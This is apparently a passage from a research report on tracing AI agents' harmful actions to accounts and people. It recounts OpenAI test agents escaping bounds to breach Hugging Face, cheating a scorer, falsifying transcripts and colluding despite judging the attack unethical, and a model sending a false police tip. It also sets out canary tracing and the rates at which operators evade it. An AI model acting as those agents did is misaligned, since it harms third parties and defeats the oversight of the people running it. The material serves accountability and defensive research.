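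Hugging Face's staff may not have read the name in the log. It was one detail among thousands of events, and it may have been in one of the encrypted messages that they deciphered later. Outsiders cannot look for it because the public version of the replay leaves out server names. The Record reports that Hugging Face did not know who was responsible when it made its disclosure, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* suggests that it found out only in the week of OpenAI's announcement.

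An analyst who did spot the name could reasonably have mistaken OpenAI for another victim, because everything else the agents used belonged to somebody with no part in the attack. It is also possible that Hugging Face had suspicions but shared them only with the police, to whom it had reported the intrusion.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the July intrusion. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal package server. On 26 May, some of the agents reached the internet and used exposed tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI has found no connection between that episode and the intrusion. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access.

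On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later the agents' traffic knocked the server offline. On 5 July responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server down, rebuilt it and reported the security flaw to its maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

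On 27 June, responders successfully traced a network scan to the right test, with none of the trouble that Hugging Face would have in July. But they misjudged how serious the incident was. According to OpenAI's report, even after the outage, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents' messages to one another meant.

OpenAI now has software that reads its models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The company says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert alone was not enough on 27 June, when staff investigated one and let the test continue. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity after a serious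 alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

### What the agents were after

Outsiders first inferred the agents' purpose from what the agents accessed. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. Thomas Wolf, a Hugging Face co-founder, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets, not looking for anything a human attacker could sell. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noted that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, they used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI had said much the same on 21 July.

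Wijk and colleagues came to a somewhat different view, finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both of which study the risks of advanced AI. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

Of the 898 tasks in the ExploitGym test, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of those may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the code that counts as proof of a solution without solving anything. But they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to fool it, and hoped that records of other test runs on Hugging Face would show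 how it decided.

Both versions describe cheating, and OpenAI's August report still describes an attempt to steal solutions. The files the agents opened are consistent with either version. Only the agents' written reasoning could distinguish between them, and Hugging Face didn't have it. A victim can often infer the general purpose of an attack from what the intruder took, but here the inference about the reason was wrong, or at least incomplete.

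Written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may not write down everything that affects its choices, and these agents were trying to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated were false in places, because an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command. OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two teams may have been looking at different copies of the logs. Either way, the agents made small changes to deceive the automated scorer and showed no interest in altering their reasoning.

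In their reasoning, the agents also recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it anyway, mostly to help the others.

None of the accounts identifies anyone who wanted the intrusion. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. People made choices that allowed the intrusion, such as switching off safeguards for the test and letting the test run after 27 June. Those choices may have been careless, but the only motive an investigator would find is a wish to measure what the models could do.

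Schneier asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. The answer may lie in the fifth step. Robert Morris released the worm on purpose, and the court that upheld his conviction ruled that prosecutors had to prove he meant to access other people's computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to damage them. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to access Hugging Face's private systems.

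Schneier also expects that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Until OpenAI came forward, little in the public evidence would have ruled out a hostile state. The intruder encrypted its messages, hid behind other people's accounts and took its most harmful actions over a weekend. The weekend timing resulted from the test starting on a Wednesday, though investigators often treat such timing as deliberate.

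### The Philadelphia tip

Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and needed to find the source. The same month, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police. The source of that tip, by contrast, was on file from the start, but nobody knew there was anything to investigate.

The police had the first chance to notice, but once the tip was in the spam folder they had no reason to ask who had sent it. An officer who did ask would have had the text and perhaps a network address, neither of which would have shown that a model wrote the tip, let alone why.

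Anthropic had the full record, and a simple rule that flagged every completed form would have picked out the session. A person could then have seen at a glance that the page belonged to a police department.

Even so, two months passed before Anthropic found the tip and told the police. Once somebody opened the right session, the first four steps required no investigation. For the fifth, the evidence again doesn't point to any human who wanted the harm, since nobody had asked for a false tip.

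The difference between nine days and two months is probably due in large part to the size of the incidents. The intruders at Hugging Face left thousands of traces and forced the company to rebuild servers, and its public disclosure alerted other companies. The tip was a single action that made almost no work for the police. A more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person, and they would still have had no reason to suspect that it came from an AI company's experiment.

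### Operators who were not hiding

OpenAI and Anthropic each controlled the agent, the model, the account and the logs. Neither had tried to conceal what it was running, and both came forward when they understood what had happened. This made the middle steps far easier than they would be for most victims. If an agent's operator notices such an incident and keeps quiet, the public may never hear about it.

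Even so, in ordinary investigations a complete log is of little use until someone has a reason to search it, as Anthropic's two months show. A specific detail that two parties can compare may also be more useful than a huge volume of evidence held by one of them. Recovering 17,613 actions had not led Hugging Face to name OpenAI publicly, but a question about a few credentials connected the two investigations within a day.

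The cases are much less informative about an operator who wants to stay hidden. Such an operator could run an open-weight model on rented machines and keep any server with a traceable name out of the attack. They would not call the victim to have stolen credentials revoked. Hugging Face would then have had only the leaked tokens, the storage account and the application at Modal, all of which belonged to third parties. It could have asked the companies hosting the accounts who had connected to them, but a careful operator would have connected to each one through another borrowed machine.

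The agents weren't hiding from human investigators either. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents reasoned about falsifying their transcripts, they had the scorer in mind. Agents instructed to mislead investigators might have removed the server's name or planted someone else's.

The cases also don't show whether the fifth step works when an operator lies. OpenAI let outside researchers read its agents' reasoning, although it could remove non-public material from what they published. Anthropic's explanation of the tip is based on its own records. Both explanations are believable, partly because neither company had anything to gain from the harm. A company whose agent had broken into a competitor's systems and copied its customer list could also say its model went too far, and an investigator would need the company's logs to check.

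## Tracing an observed action back to an account

OpenAI and Anthropic could read their own agents' logs. A victim whose attacker doesn't identify itself usually can't tell which model provider to ask, and a provider that wants to help may not know what to look for. For example, a shop can report that an agent tried to break into its site at three in the afternoon, but the provider may have had thousands of sessions running then, and its logs record text sent to a model rather than visits to the shop's site.

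### The observability gap

Chocron and colleagues model this as an information gap between the model provider and an authority acting for the victim, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team. The authority can watch the agent and interact with it, but can't see its calls to the model or the account behind them. The provider can see the calls and the account, but not what the agent does outside those calls, or what the operator's software does to incoming text before the model reads it.

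Human intruders leave investigators with a similar gap, and Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation can close it in individual cases. They argue that investigators won't be able to keep up once agents cause incidents at machine speed. They support this with indirect evidence, citing the growing number of reported software flaws and a forecast of how many business applications will include agents. Neither figure measures how many incidents investigators failed to trace.

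### Planting a signal and searching for it

Chocron and colleagues propose to bridge the gap with canaries, which are distinctive signals planted in content the agent will read. If the agent's software passes that content to a hosted model, the signal ends up in the provider's log, next to an account. The protocol works like this:

1. The authority works out what the agent reads. A scam agent reads its victims' replies, for example, and an agent that breaks into websites reads the servers' responses.
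2. The authority draws up a list of possible signals, picks a few at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into content the agent will read.
3. It notes the time at which the agent reads the content.
4. It sends the chosen signals to each participating provider, with a narrow time window and the number of signals that must turn up.
5. Each provider searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those with enough signals.
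6. The provider reviews the matches. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the result to the authority for further investigation.

Because the provider does the searching, the authority doesn't see unrelated sessions, and honest operators don't have to register their agents. But the provider has to keep usable logs, answer honestly and not tell the operator about the request.

Planting a canary is easiest when the agent accepts messages. The target of a romance scam can reply with text the authority has prepared, and the reply's timestamp gives the time. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. An agent working through a company's staff list is fairly predictable, so the authority can leave canaries with the next few people, along with a trigger that records when the agent opens them. If the authority guesses wrong, the agent never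 reads the canary, but the mistake doesn't incriminate anyone else.

A canary doesn't always have to be planted. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long string in the agent's input as a canary if no other session in the window contains it. For example, if a thief's model read a stolen email, a sentence from that email could identify the session. Hugging Face might have found OpenAI sooner by asking providers to search for text from its private repositories.

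### Exact text and meaning

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as the reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a message to a support agent. A provider can find it with an ordinary text search, and two customers are very unlikely to send the same code within a few minutes of each other. But the code has to arrive intact. Speech-recognition software may transcribe it incorrectly, a web agent may discard it when simplifying a page, and an agent with a long history may replace old messages with a summary that omits it.

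Whether a tracking code survives filtering depends on where the authority puts it. In one test, Chocron and colleagues placed a filter between an agent and the websites it was attacking, and told it to remove anything that looked like a tracking code. About 90 per cent of codes in filenames got through, compared with 24 per cent of codes in a page's hidden metadata. Removing a filename breaks a link that the agent may need, while removing metadata usually breaks nothing.

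An operator who wants to avoid being traced can have a program reword everything before the model reads it, which destroys exact-string canaries without the operator having to find them. To trace such operators, Chocron and colleagues use canaries carried by meaning, such as a caller's mood in a phone conversation or the subject and layout of a web page. The provider looks for these with a classifier instead of a text search, so the signal can still be detected after rewording, translation or summary.

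Many callers are angry, so a single property like this can't identify a session. The authority therefore plants *k* properties, and the provider reports a session only if it finds at least *m* of them. A list of 30 properties has 142,506 possible sets of five, so the list can be public as long as the choice is secret. Setting *m* lower than *k* lets the provider find a session even when some of the properties are lost, but it also makes the provider report more innocent sessions.

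Chocron and colleagues had a language model suggest properties, estimated how common each one was from 500 ordinary examples, and kept those that were neither very rare nor very common. An operator could easily spot a very rare property, and a very common one would barely narrow the search.

### Three tests

The conversation test used synthetic twelve-turn chats written by Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The 30 possible signals were habits of speech, such as inserting Latin phrases or dismissing an objection before anyone has raised it. A model planted a signal by rewriting one of the user's messages to show the habit.

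For the web test, Chocron and colleagues rewrote 10,000 real web pages to include signals from a list of 28. Most of the signals were kinds of website, such as a gambling site or a library catalogue. In the cyber test, which used the same list, an agent running on another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, tried to find hidden strings on 15 deliberately vulnerable websites.

With five planted signals (*k* = 5), the results were:

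| | Web | Conversation | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals required (*m*) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Marked sessions found | 96.9% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Found after general rewording | 96.2% | 83.1% | 92.9% |
| Found after rewriting by an operator who knows the list | 93.9% | 19.2% | 71.4% |
| Unmarked sessions matched by mistake | 10.6% | 1.5% | 3.6% |

An operator who knows the list can look for each listed property and replace it. This worked well in conversations, where each habit appeared in a single message. It did little on web pages, because a page's purpose is repeated in its menus, headings, text and metadata, and the rewriting missed some of these.

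The false-positive rates depend heavily on the threshold. Requiring all five signals on web pages would cut false matches from 10.6 to 2.0 per cent, but the provider would find only 86.3 per cent of marked pages.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Real people write less uniformly than a small model does, so false matches could be more common in real chats, and no provider has tried the search on its own logs. In the web and cyber tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to search. Chocron and colleagues also discarded any marked cyber page on which the classifier found none of the planted signals, which removed some of the pages it was most likely to miss. The cyber false-positive rate comes from only 150 unmarked sessions, so each mistaken match moves it by about 0.7 percentage points.

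### What evasion costs the operator

Chocron and colleagues argue that an operator can't remove these signals without also removing information the agent needs. In conversations with nine planted signals, targeted rewriting reduced recovery from 100 to 84.7 per cent. It also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28 per cent of the names and 27 per cent of the numbers. A scam agent that loses the name of its victim's bank or the agreed amount will have trouble completing the scam.

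In the cyber test, rewriting lowered the agent's success rate from 39 to 17 per cent with six planted signals, and from 31 to 9 per cent with seven. With five, the setting in the table, the agent succeeded in seven of 28 sessions with rewriting and six of 28 without. Overall, there is reasonable evidence that rewriting makes the agent less successful, but none in the five-signal setting, where rewriting cut recovery to 71.4 per cent.

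An operator could also suppress part of the list in everything the agent reads. If the list has *n* properties and the operator removes *s* of them perfectly, the chance of escaping a match is:

chance of escape = Σ C(*s*, *i*) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *i*) / C(*n*, *k*), summed from *i* = *k* − *m* + 1 to *k*

In the conversation test, the operator had to remove at least three of the five secret signals, which were among 30 habits. Removing 15 of the habits from every message would work half the time, removing 20 would work 81 per cent of the time, and the operator would have to remove 28 to guarantee success.

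The operator's surest way to avoid a match is to drop any conversation or page that contains enough listed properties to produce one. Ordinary material often contains that many, because the operator has to count every property on the list while the provider counts only the secret ones. At stricter thresholds, this operator would discard 84 per cent of unmarked conversations, 46 per cent of web pages and 43 per cent of cyber sessions. A scammer who dropped that many conversations would lose most of their business, but someone scraping the web for personal details might accept losing half the pages, since there are always more.

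### Ten thousand sessions in the window

Suppose an agent reads a marked web page, and its provider has 10,000 active sessions during the search window. The authority uses a strict setting in which the provider must find six of seven planted signals. At this setting, Chocron and colleagues found 76.7 per cent of marked pages and wrongly matched 0.23 per cent of unmarked ones.

The provider's list would therefore include the right session about three times in four, along with about 23 false matches. Each match would have only about a 3 per cent chance of being the right one, so it would be indefensible to suspend every account on the list. But the list would still be much shorter than 10,000 sessions, and a reviewer could read two dozen transcripts in a day.

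The authority may also not know which provider to ask. If it sends the request to five providers with 10,000 active sessions each, it should expect about 115 false matches.

A second planting would help a great deal if its errors were independent of those in the first:

| | Right session found | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| One planting | 76.7% | 23 |
| Two plantings, a match on either | 94.6% | 46 |
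| Two plantings, a match on both | 58.8% | 0.05 |

If the provider requires both matches, it misses the right session more often, but by Bayes' rule a session that matches both times is about 92 per cent likely to be the right one.

The errors probably aren't independent, though. If the agent's software summarises every page and loses the signals in the first, it will probably lose those in the second too. Sessions that pass once would therefore tend to pass again, and requiring both matches would miss fewer sessions than the table indicates.

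False matches are also likely to recur, which is more serious. In the cyber test, an unmarked session set off an average of 6.3 of the 28 detectors, or about 22 per cent. If the detectors fired independently, seven chosen at random would all fire in about 3 unmarked sessions in 100,000. The measured rate was 1.8 per cent, roughly 600 times as high. The sample is small, but a gap this large suggests that some sessions set off nearly every detector and so would match almost any choice of signals. If even a third of the 23 false matches recurred, the provider would have about eight innocent sessions left instead of almost none.

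Large customers create another problem when the two plantings reach different sessions. The provider then has to compare accounts, and an account with many sessions is more likely to match by chance. Even if all the errors are independent, an account with 50 sessions in each window has about an 11 per cent chance of at least one false match in the first window and a 1.2 per cent chance of at least one in both. If 200 such accounts made up the 10,000 sessions, two or three would match both times by chance.

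Planting more signals may be better than requiring more of them to survive. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small unsigned experiment, found 47.5 per cent of reworded chats when it required both of two signals, and 78.5 per cent when it required two of three. There were no false matches among 200 unmarked chats, but a test of that size could easily miss a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, which would mean 50 false matches in the example.

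An authority would benefit from planting an exact code alongside the other signals. This takes almost no effort, and if the operator isn't filtering the agent's input, a single search will probably identify the account.

### What the alternatives supply

Other methods of tracing agents supply different links in the chain from an action to a person:

| Method | What it can identify | What it depends on |
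|---|---|---|
| Canary | The session and account | A hosted model reading the signal |
| Model fingerprint | The model | Samples of that model in similar software |
| Ordinary watermark | The model | Enough text, not heavily reworded |
| Watermark with a user ID | The account | The provider marking its customers' text |
| Agent identifier | The agent, and perhaps its operator | The deployer attaching it |
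| Authenticated delegation | The person who authorised the agent | The person and the platform both using the scheme |
| Legal process | The person behind an account, and sometimes the account | A valid order, and records that still exist |

None of these establishes what the person intended. A canary comes closest, because the session it finds normally contains the agent's instructions.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

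In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tested whether a website can identify the model behind a browsing agent. They ran 14 models with the same browser software on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded their clicks, scrolling, typing and pauses. Their classifier used only these records and reached an F1 score of 96 per cent for the easiest model to identify and 45 per cent for the hardest. Random guessing would score about 7 per cent.

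The fingerprint depends on both the model and the browser software. The classifier did little better than chance when trained on one piece of browser software and tested on another, though training on both brought the score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. It was also poor at recognising when a model was not one it had been trained on. *Whose Agent Are You?* instead gave three open-source agents the same model, so that its classifier would learn to identify the agent software rather than the model.

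Thousands of customers use the same model, so a fingerprint can't identify a single customer. The authority can use it to decide which provider to ask first, which would reduce the false matches that come from asking all of them. This works less well for open-weight models, since many companies host the same ones.

A watermark is a detectable pattern in the text a model writes. In the most common kind, the software divides the model's vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list before each word and nudges the model towards green words. A detector then checks whether a text contains more green words than expected by chance. Chocron and colleagues object that rewording destroys the pattern, and that a watermark can at best identify the model that wrote a text, not the account that used the model.

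The second objection is too strong, because some newer watermarks also carry a message. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) notes that the message can include a user identifier or a time. In *QuantileMark* (2026), only the provider can read the identifier and link it to a customer. A scam victim could then send the provider the messages they received, and nobody would need to plant anything.

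Rewording a text can still make it harder to recover the identifier, though studies disagree about how serious the problem is. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* found that recovery was still fragile when someone changed the text. *HiMark* (2026) reports 90 per cent accuracy after paraphrasing, for a 32-bit message in a text of 300 tokens (word fragments). Thirty-two bits can distinguish more than four billion accounts. But if the 90 per cent refers to individual bits, about three of the 32 would be wrong, and without error correction the identifier could point to a different customer.

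A watermark also needs text to carry it. The mailbox thief's agent writes search terms and copies files, so the mail service has no watermarked text to send for checking. Researchers have tried to hide identifiers in an agent's choices instead. *AgentMark* (2026) uses the identifier to guide which action the agent chooses during planning, while keeping each possible action about as likely as before.

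*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) has a similar design, in which the agent's owner embeds the identifier and logs how likely each available action was. Anyone with the secret key can fabricate evidence for any identifier, so the scheme is reliable only if key holders are honest. It could help an honest owner show which actions came from their agent, but a thief has no reason to use it.

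### Identifiers and delegation

An agent could carry an identifier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and making information about the instance available to whoever deals with it. Such an identifier is more specific than a signed web request, which may identify only the company behind the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that an identifier could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer, or show only that an agent was involved.

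With such an identifier, a mail service could report a particular agent instead of a time and a description. The deployer could then stop that agent without affecting its other customers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes both as uses for identifiers, but warns that thieves could steal them and that attackers could use them to target particular agents and their users. Somebody also has to know what the identifier refers to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet can look up.

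In authenticated delegation, a user grants an agent specific permissions through a credential that a platform can check. The platform can then learn that its visitor is an agent, whom it acts for and what that person allowed. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), the proposals for this extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which many websites already use to let people sign in through another service. The most concrete versions are for shopping. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction, and Visa has a protocol for authenticating agents to merchants.

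An investigator can use delegation to trace an action directly to a person without finding out which model the agent used. However, the token in the mailbox case already identifies the employee, whoever is responsible. A mandate tied to one transaction is better evidence than a token that opens the whole mailbox. If the employee had authorised her assistant only to summarise that day's mail, an investigator could see at once that copying 4,000 messages exceeded the mandate, and the mail service could have refused the request.

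Identifiers and delegation will be most useful when the operator is honest and the agent is misconfigured, hijacked or out of control. A malicious operator can leave them off, as with signed requests.

### Warrants that begin with a prompt

Police usually need legal process to identify the person behind an account. OpenAI (2025) requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses what a user wrote, and at least a subpoena for other account information. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that federal law requires a warrant for a model's answers as well as the user's prompts.

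Investigators can sometimes use a warrant to find the account too. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. An undercover agent had been chatting with the anonymous administrator of websites that hosted child abuse material. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some prompts and answers. The government then asked OpenAI for the account that had entered a specific prompt and received two specific long answers. OpenAI apparently complied, and the authorities arrested a suspect.

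The quoted text worked much like an exact-text canary, although nobody had planted it. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely because the request specified so much text. The case also suggests that OpenAI can already run this kind of search, although outsiders don't know how far back it can go or how much work it takes.

A search for meaning-based canaries would be far less precise and could return about 23 uninvolved customers. It also fits poorly with OpenAI's policy, which requires requests to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The authority can't do that because it doesn't yet know the account. OpenAI also normally notifies users before disclosing their data, but the canary protocol requires that the operator not find out. The policy allows exceptions, and a court can order secrecy.

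American courts haven't settled whether police may search everyone's records to find a suspect. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Chatrie* that police conducted a search under the Constitution when they obtained phone location data from Google to identify who had been near a robbery. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the court left open whether the warrant was valid, and that the ruling may affect warrants to identify everyone who entered a certain search term. Searching users' records for a particular prompt raises the same question. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the ChatGPT request appropriately scoped but warns that governments could misuse the technique without safeguards.

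Companies can also make such searches impossible by changing what they store. Google stopped keeping users' location history on its servers, so it can no longer answer the kind of warrant used in *Chatrie*. Similarly, a model provider that kept no prompts could not search for a canary afterwards. If records exist, a valid request to OpenAI can preserve them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authority asks again, which could keep a session that would otherwise be deleted after 30 days.

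### Agents that leave nothing to find

A canary works only if a model reads it. The firm in the mailbox case could plant a marked invoice, but it would never reach the provider's log if the thief's software copied the messages in bulk straight to the cloud drive. A canary placed in a reply would also fail if the agent sends abusive messages and ignores the replies. Victims may also be unwilling to let an attack continue long enough for the agent to read the canary.

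Every provider has to build the search and agree to run it, and the authority can't see activity at a provider that declines. An empty result could mean the agent used another provider, its software removed the signals, or the provider had already deleted the text. Meaning-based searches must run even sooner, because Chocron and colleagues expect the provider to keep the data its classifier needs only in a short-lived cache. The account found by a successful search may belong to a reseller or to someone whose API key was stolen.

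If the operator runs an open-weight model on their own machines, there is no provider to ask. They can also remove a watermark or never add one. A fingerprint might still work, since most of the models Lugoloobi and colleagues tested were open-weight, but it would identify only the model, which anyone could have downloaded.

Chocron and colleagues reply that even capable attackers rely on hosted models. They cite the espionage campaign that used Claude Code and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. These cases show that some serious attackers accept the risk of being logged, but they don't show how many others avoid that risk.

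## Who can be expected to act on the evidence

A model provider that could find the session behind a theft may not be required to look for it. It may owe the victim nothing, and its promises to its customers may limit what it can disclose. Platforms and deploying organisations can also notice a good deal of misuse that nobody can force them to act on.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed a way to assign such duties in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that accident law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. One way to do this is to make the party that could prevent the harm most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", pay for the harm even if it did nothing wrong. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

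Suppose hijacked mail assistants cause $10 million of harm a year, and each party can take one precaution. All the figures are invented, and the costs include lost convenience:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented | Remaining harm plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0% | $10 million |
| Provider screens every session | $4 million | 60% | $8 million |
| Mail service asks owners to confirm bulk transfers | $1 million | 30% | $8 million |
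| Firms stop assistants sending data outside | $2 million | 50% | $7 million |

The firms can avoid the harm at the lowest cost here. If the precautions work independently, adding the mail service's check lowers the total cost to $6.5 million. Adding the provider's screening then raises it to $8.4 million, because the firms and the mail service have already prevented most of the harm. Making all three responsible can therefore cost more than making one party responsible.

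Who can be expected to act also depends on the kind of harm. A fraudster who runs an agent from his own account has no employer to restrict its permissions, so the last row of the table does not apply.

In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, asking who is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it and then act on the result. The observability gap makes this version awkward to apply to agents, because the party that can close the account often can't see the harm.

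### Providers first

The case for starting with providers is that they control the model and its release. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers have "far greater leverage" over misuse than the organisations that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability, who can use it and which safeguards come with it. A safeguard built into the model protects every customer at once, so thousands of developers don't have to build their own versions. The EU's AI Act follows a similar logic and places its most demanding duties against misuse on the providers of the most capable models.

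There is some evidence that a provider's safeguards can make a large difference. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI tested how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during the same hacking benchmark. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT service. But those models were going beyond their assigned task, whereas a criminal who wants the break-in would try to get around the safeguards.

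A provider also has little control over what customers build once they have access. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that refusals and filters work much better on a single harmful request than on a long series of harmless-looking steps. The mailbox thief's request to move "my invoices" would probably pass, and if he used an open-weight model, there would be no provider to stop him.

Supporters of this position can reply that a provider could have a duty to act on specific evidence from outsiders, rather than to recognise every theft by itself. Such evidence might be a sentence from a stolen email and the time the agent read it. Searching for the matching session should take far less work than judging every session, and only the provider can do it. This reply is convincing for hosted models but not for open-weight ones.

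### Platforms first

A platform sees the harmful act whichever model is behind it. If a mail service delays bulk transfers, the same rule can slow down a hijacked assistant, a thief using an open-weight model and a human intruder. A platform can also sometimes undo the damage by freezing a payment or restoring deleted files, whereas a model provider can usually stop only the agent's next step.

A platform has to judge an agent's actions without knowing their purpose. If it had to pay for every theft it missed, it would probably flag agents on weaker evidence and block many more honest ones. A platform with a rival product would also gain a respectable excuse for keeping competitors' agents out, which is part of why Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is difficult.

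Some platforms are almost abandoned and have nobody monitoring them, so their operators can hardly be expected to run a detection team. DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, had received about 20 edits in ten years when OpenAI's agents began using it as a message board. Outside researchers later found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

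A platform's duty to act could depend on its size and on the action involved. A bank or large mail service might have to confirm risky transfers, while a small site would need only a working address for complaints. Large services already use such checks against human thieves, so extending them to agents should be fairly cheap. The checks would still fail when the owner of a hijacked assistant approves the transfer.

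### Deploying organisations first

A company that connects an AI assistant to its email decides what the assistant can read, change and send. Removing a permission is often the easiest precaution, because the company does not have to monitor anyone's messages or guess anyone's intent.

Gardhouse and colleagues are concerned that the EU AI Act requires comparatively little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use. Deployers of high-risk systems, which include some used in courts and education, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep logs. An ordinary mail assistant may not count as high-risk. The EU has also delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

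This approach doesn't protect against a criminal who deploys his own agent. It can also be unfair to honest firms. Gardhouse and colleagues note that American software companies have sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had little practical control over the risk. A small firm can restrict its assistant, but it can't easily find out how often a hostile email would hijack the model it rents.

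The fairest approach would hold a firm responsible only for what it controls, such as permissions, the lifetime of credentials and its own logs, and require the model provider to warn it about the model's weaknesses. The AI Act already requires model providers to give companies that build on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and can't do. But Gardhouse and colleagues consider this requirement underspecified, since a provider might offer only general caveats and its customers have few ways to demand more.

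### Shared duties

In the mailbox case, the mail service has a record of the transfer, the provider has the agent's instructions, and the firm can ask the employee what she wanted, so none of them can investigate well alone. The least burdensome precaution also varies by case, from narrowing a hijacked assistant's permissions to closing a fraudster's account, so a rule that always required the same party to act first would often place that duty on the wrong one.

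When several companies jointly build and run an agent, each can plausibly argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm, so none of them may act on a duty they all share. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem.

If the platform, the provider and the deploying organisation had separate tasks with deadlines, it would be harder for any of them to excuse inaction by saying the job was someone else's, because the others could show whose it was. The platform could be required to preserve its records and send the provider a specific report. The provider could be required to search its logs, preserve any matching session and reply by a fixed date. Meanwhile, the deploying organisation could be required to cancel the agent's credentials and question its staff.

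This is the strongest of the four positions because it gives each task to a party that has the evidence for it. It requires the provider to search and respond when someone complains, but not to reveal a customer's name to anyone who does. But sharing is not a reason for all three parties to monitor everything, as the invented figures show. A duty to answer specific reports is easier to justify than a duty to screen every session.

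### Privacy and wrongful bans

If 1 in 100,000 sessions is malicious, a provider that screens them all examines 99,999 harmless sessions for every malicious one. People put medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work into their prompts. A classifier that only scores the text intrudes less than a human reader, but a person may read the sessions it flags, and most of those will be harmless. Text that a provider keeps for investigations can also leak, and courts can order the provider to hand it over.

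Searching only after a specific report exposes fewer people, especially if the report contains an exact phrase. A vaguer search is more intrusive. In the earlier example of signals carried by meaning, one search of 10,000 sessions returned about 23 uninvolved customers.

Those customers may also lose their accounts. About 3 per cent of the appeals against Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 succeeded. If the same share of all 1.45 million bans were mistaken, the company would have wrongly banned about 47,000 accounts. The real number may well be lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But some wrongly banned users may have opened an account with another company instead of appealing.

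A mistaken ban does more damage when agents depend on the account. Someone who loses a chat account can use another service, but a firm could lose its billing, customer support and mail assistants all at once. Pausing one session or cancelling one key would limit the harm while a person reviews the case. The review would matter even more if outsiders' reports could trigger bans, because a competitor could send a false report.

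### Safeguards that blocked the defenders

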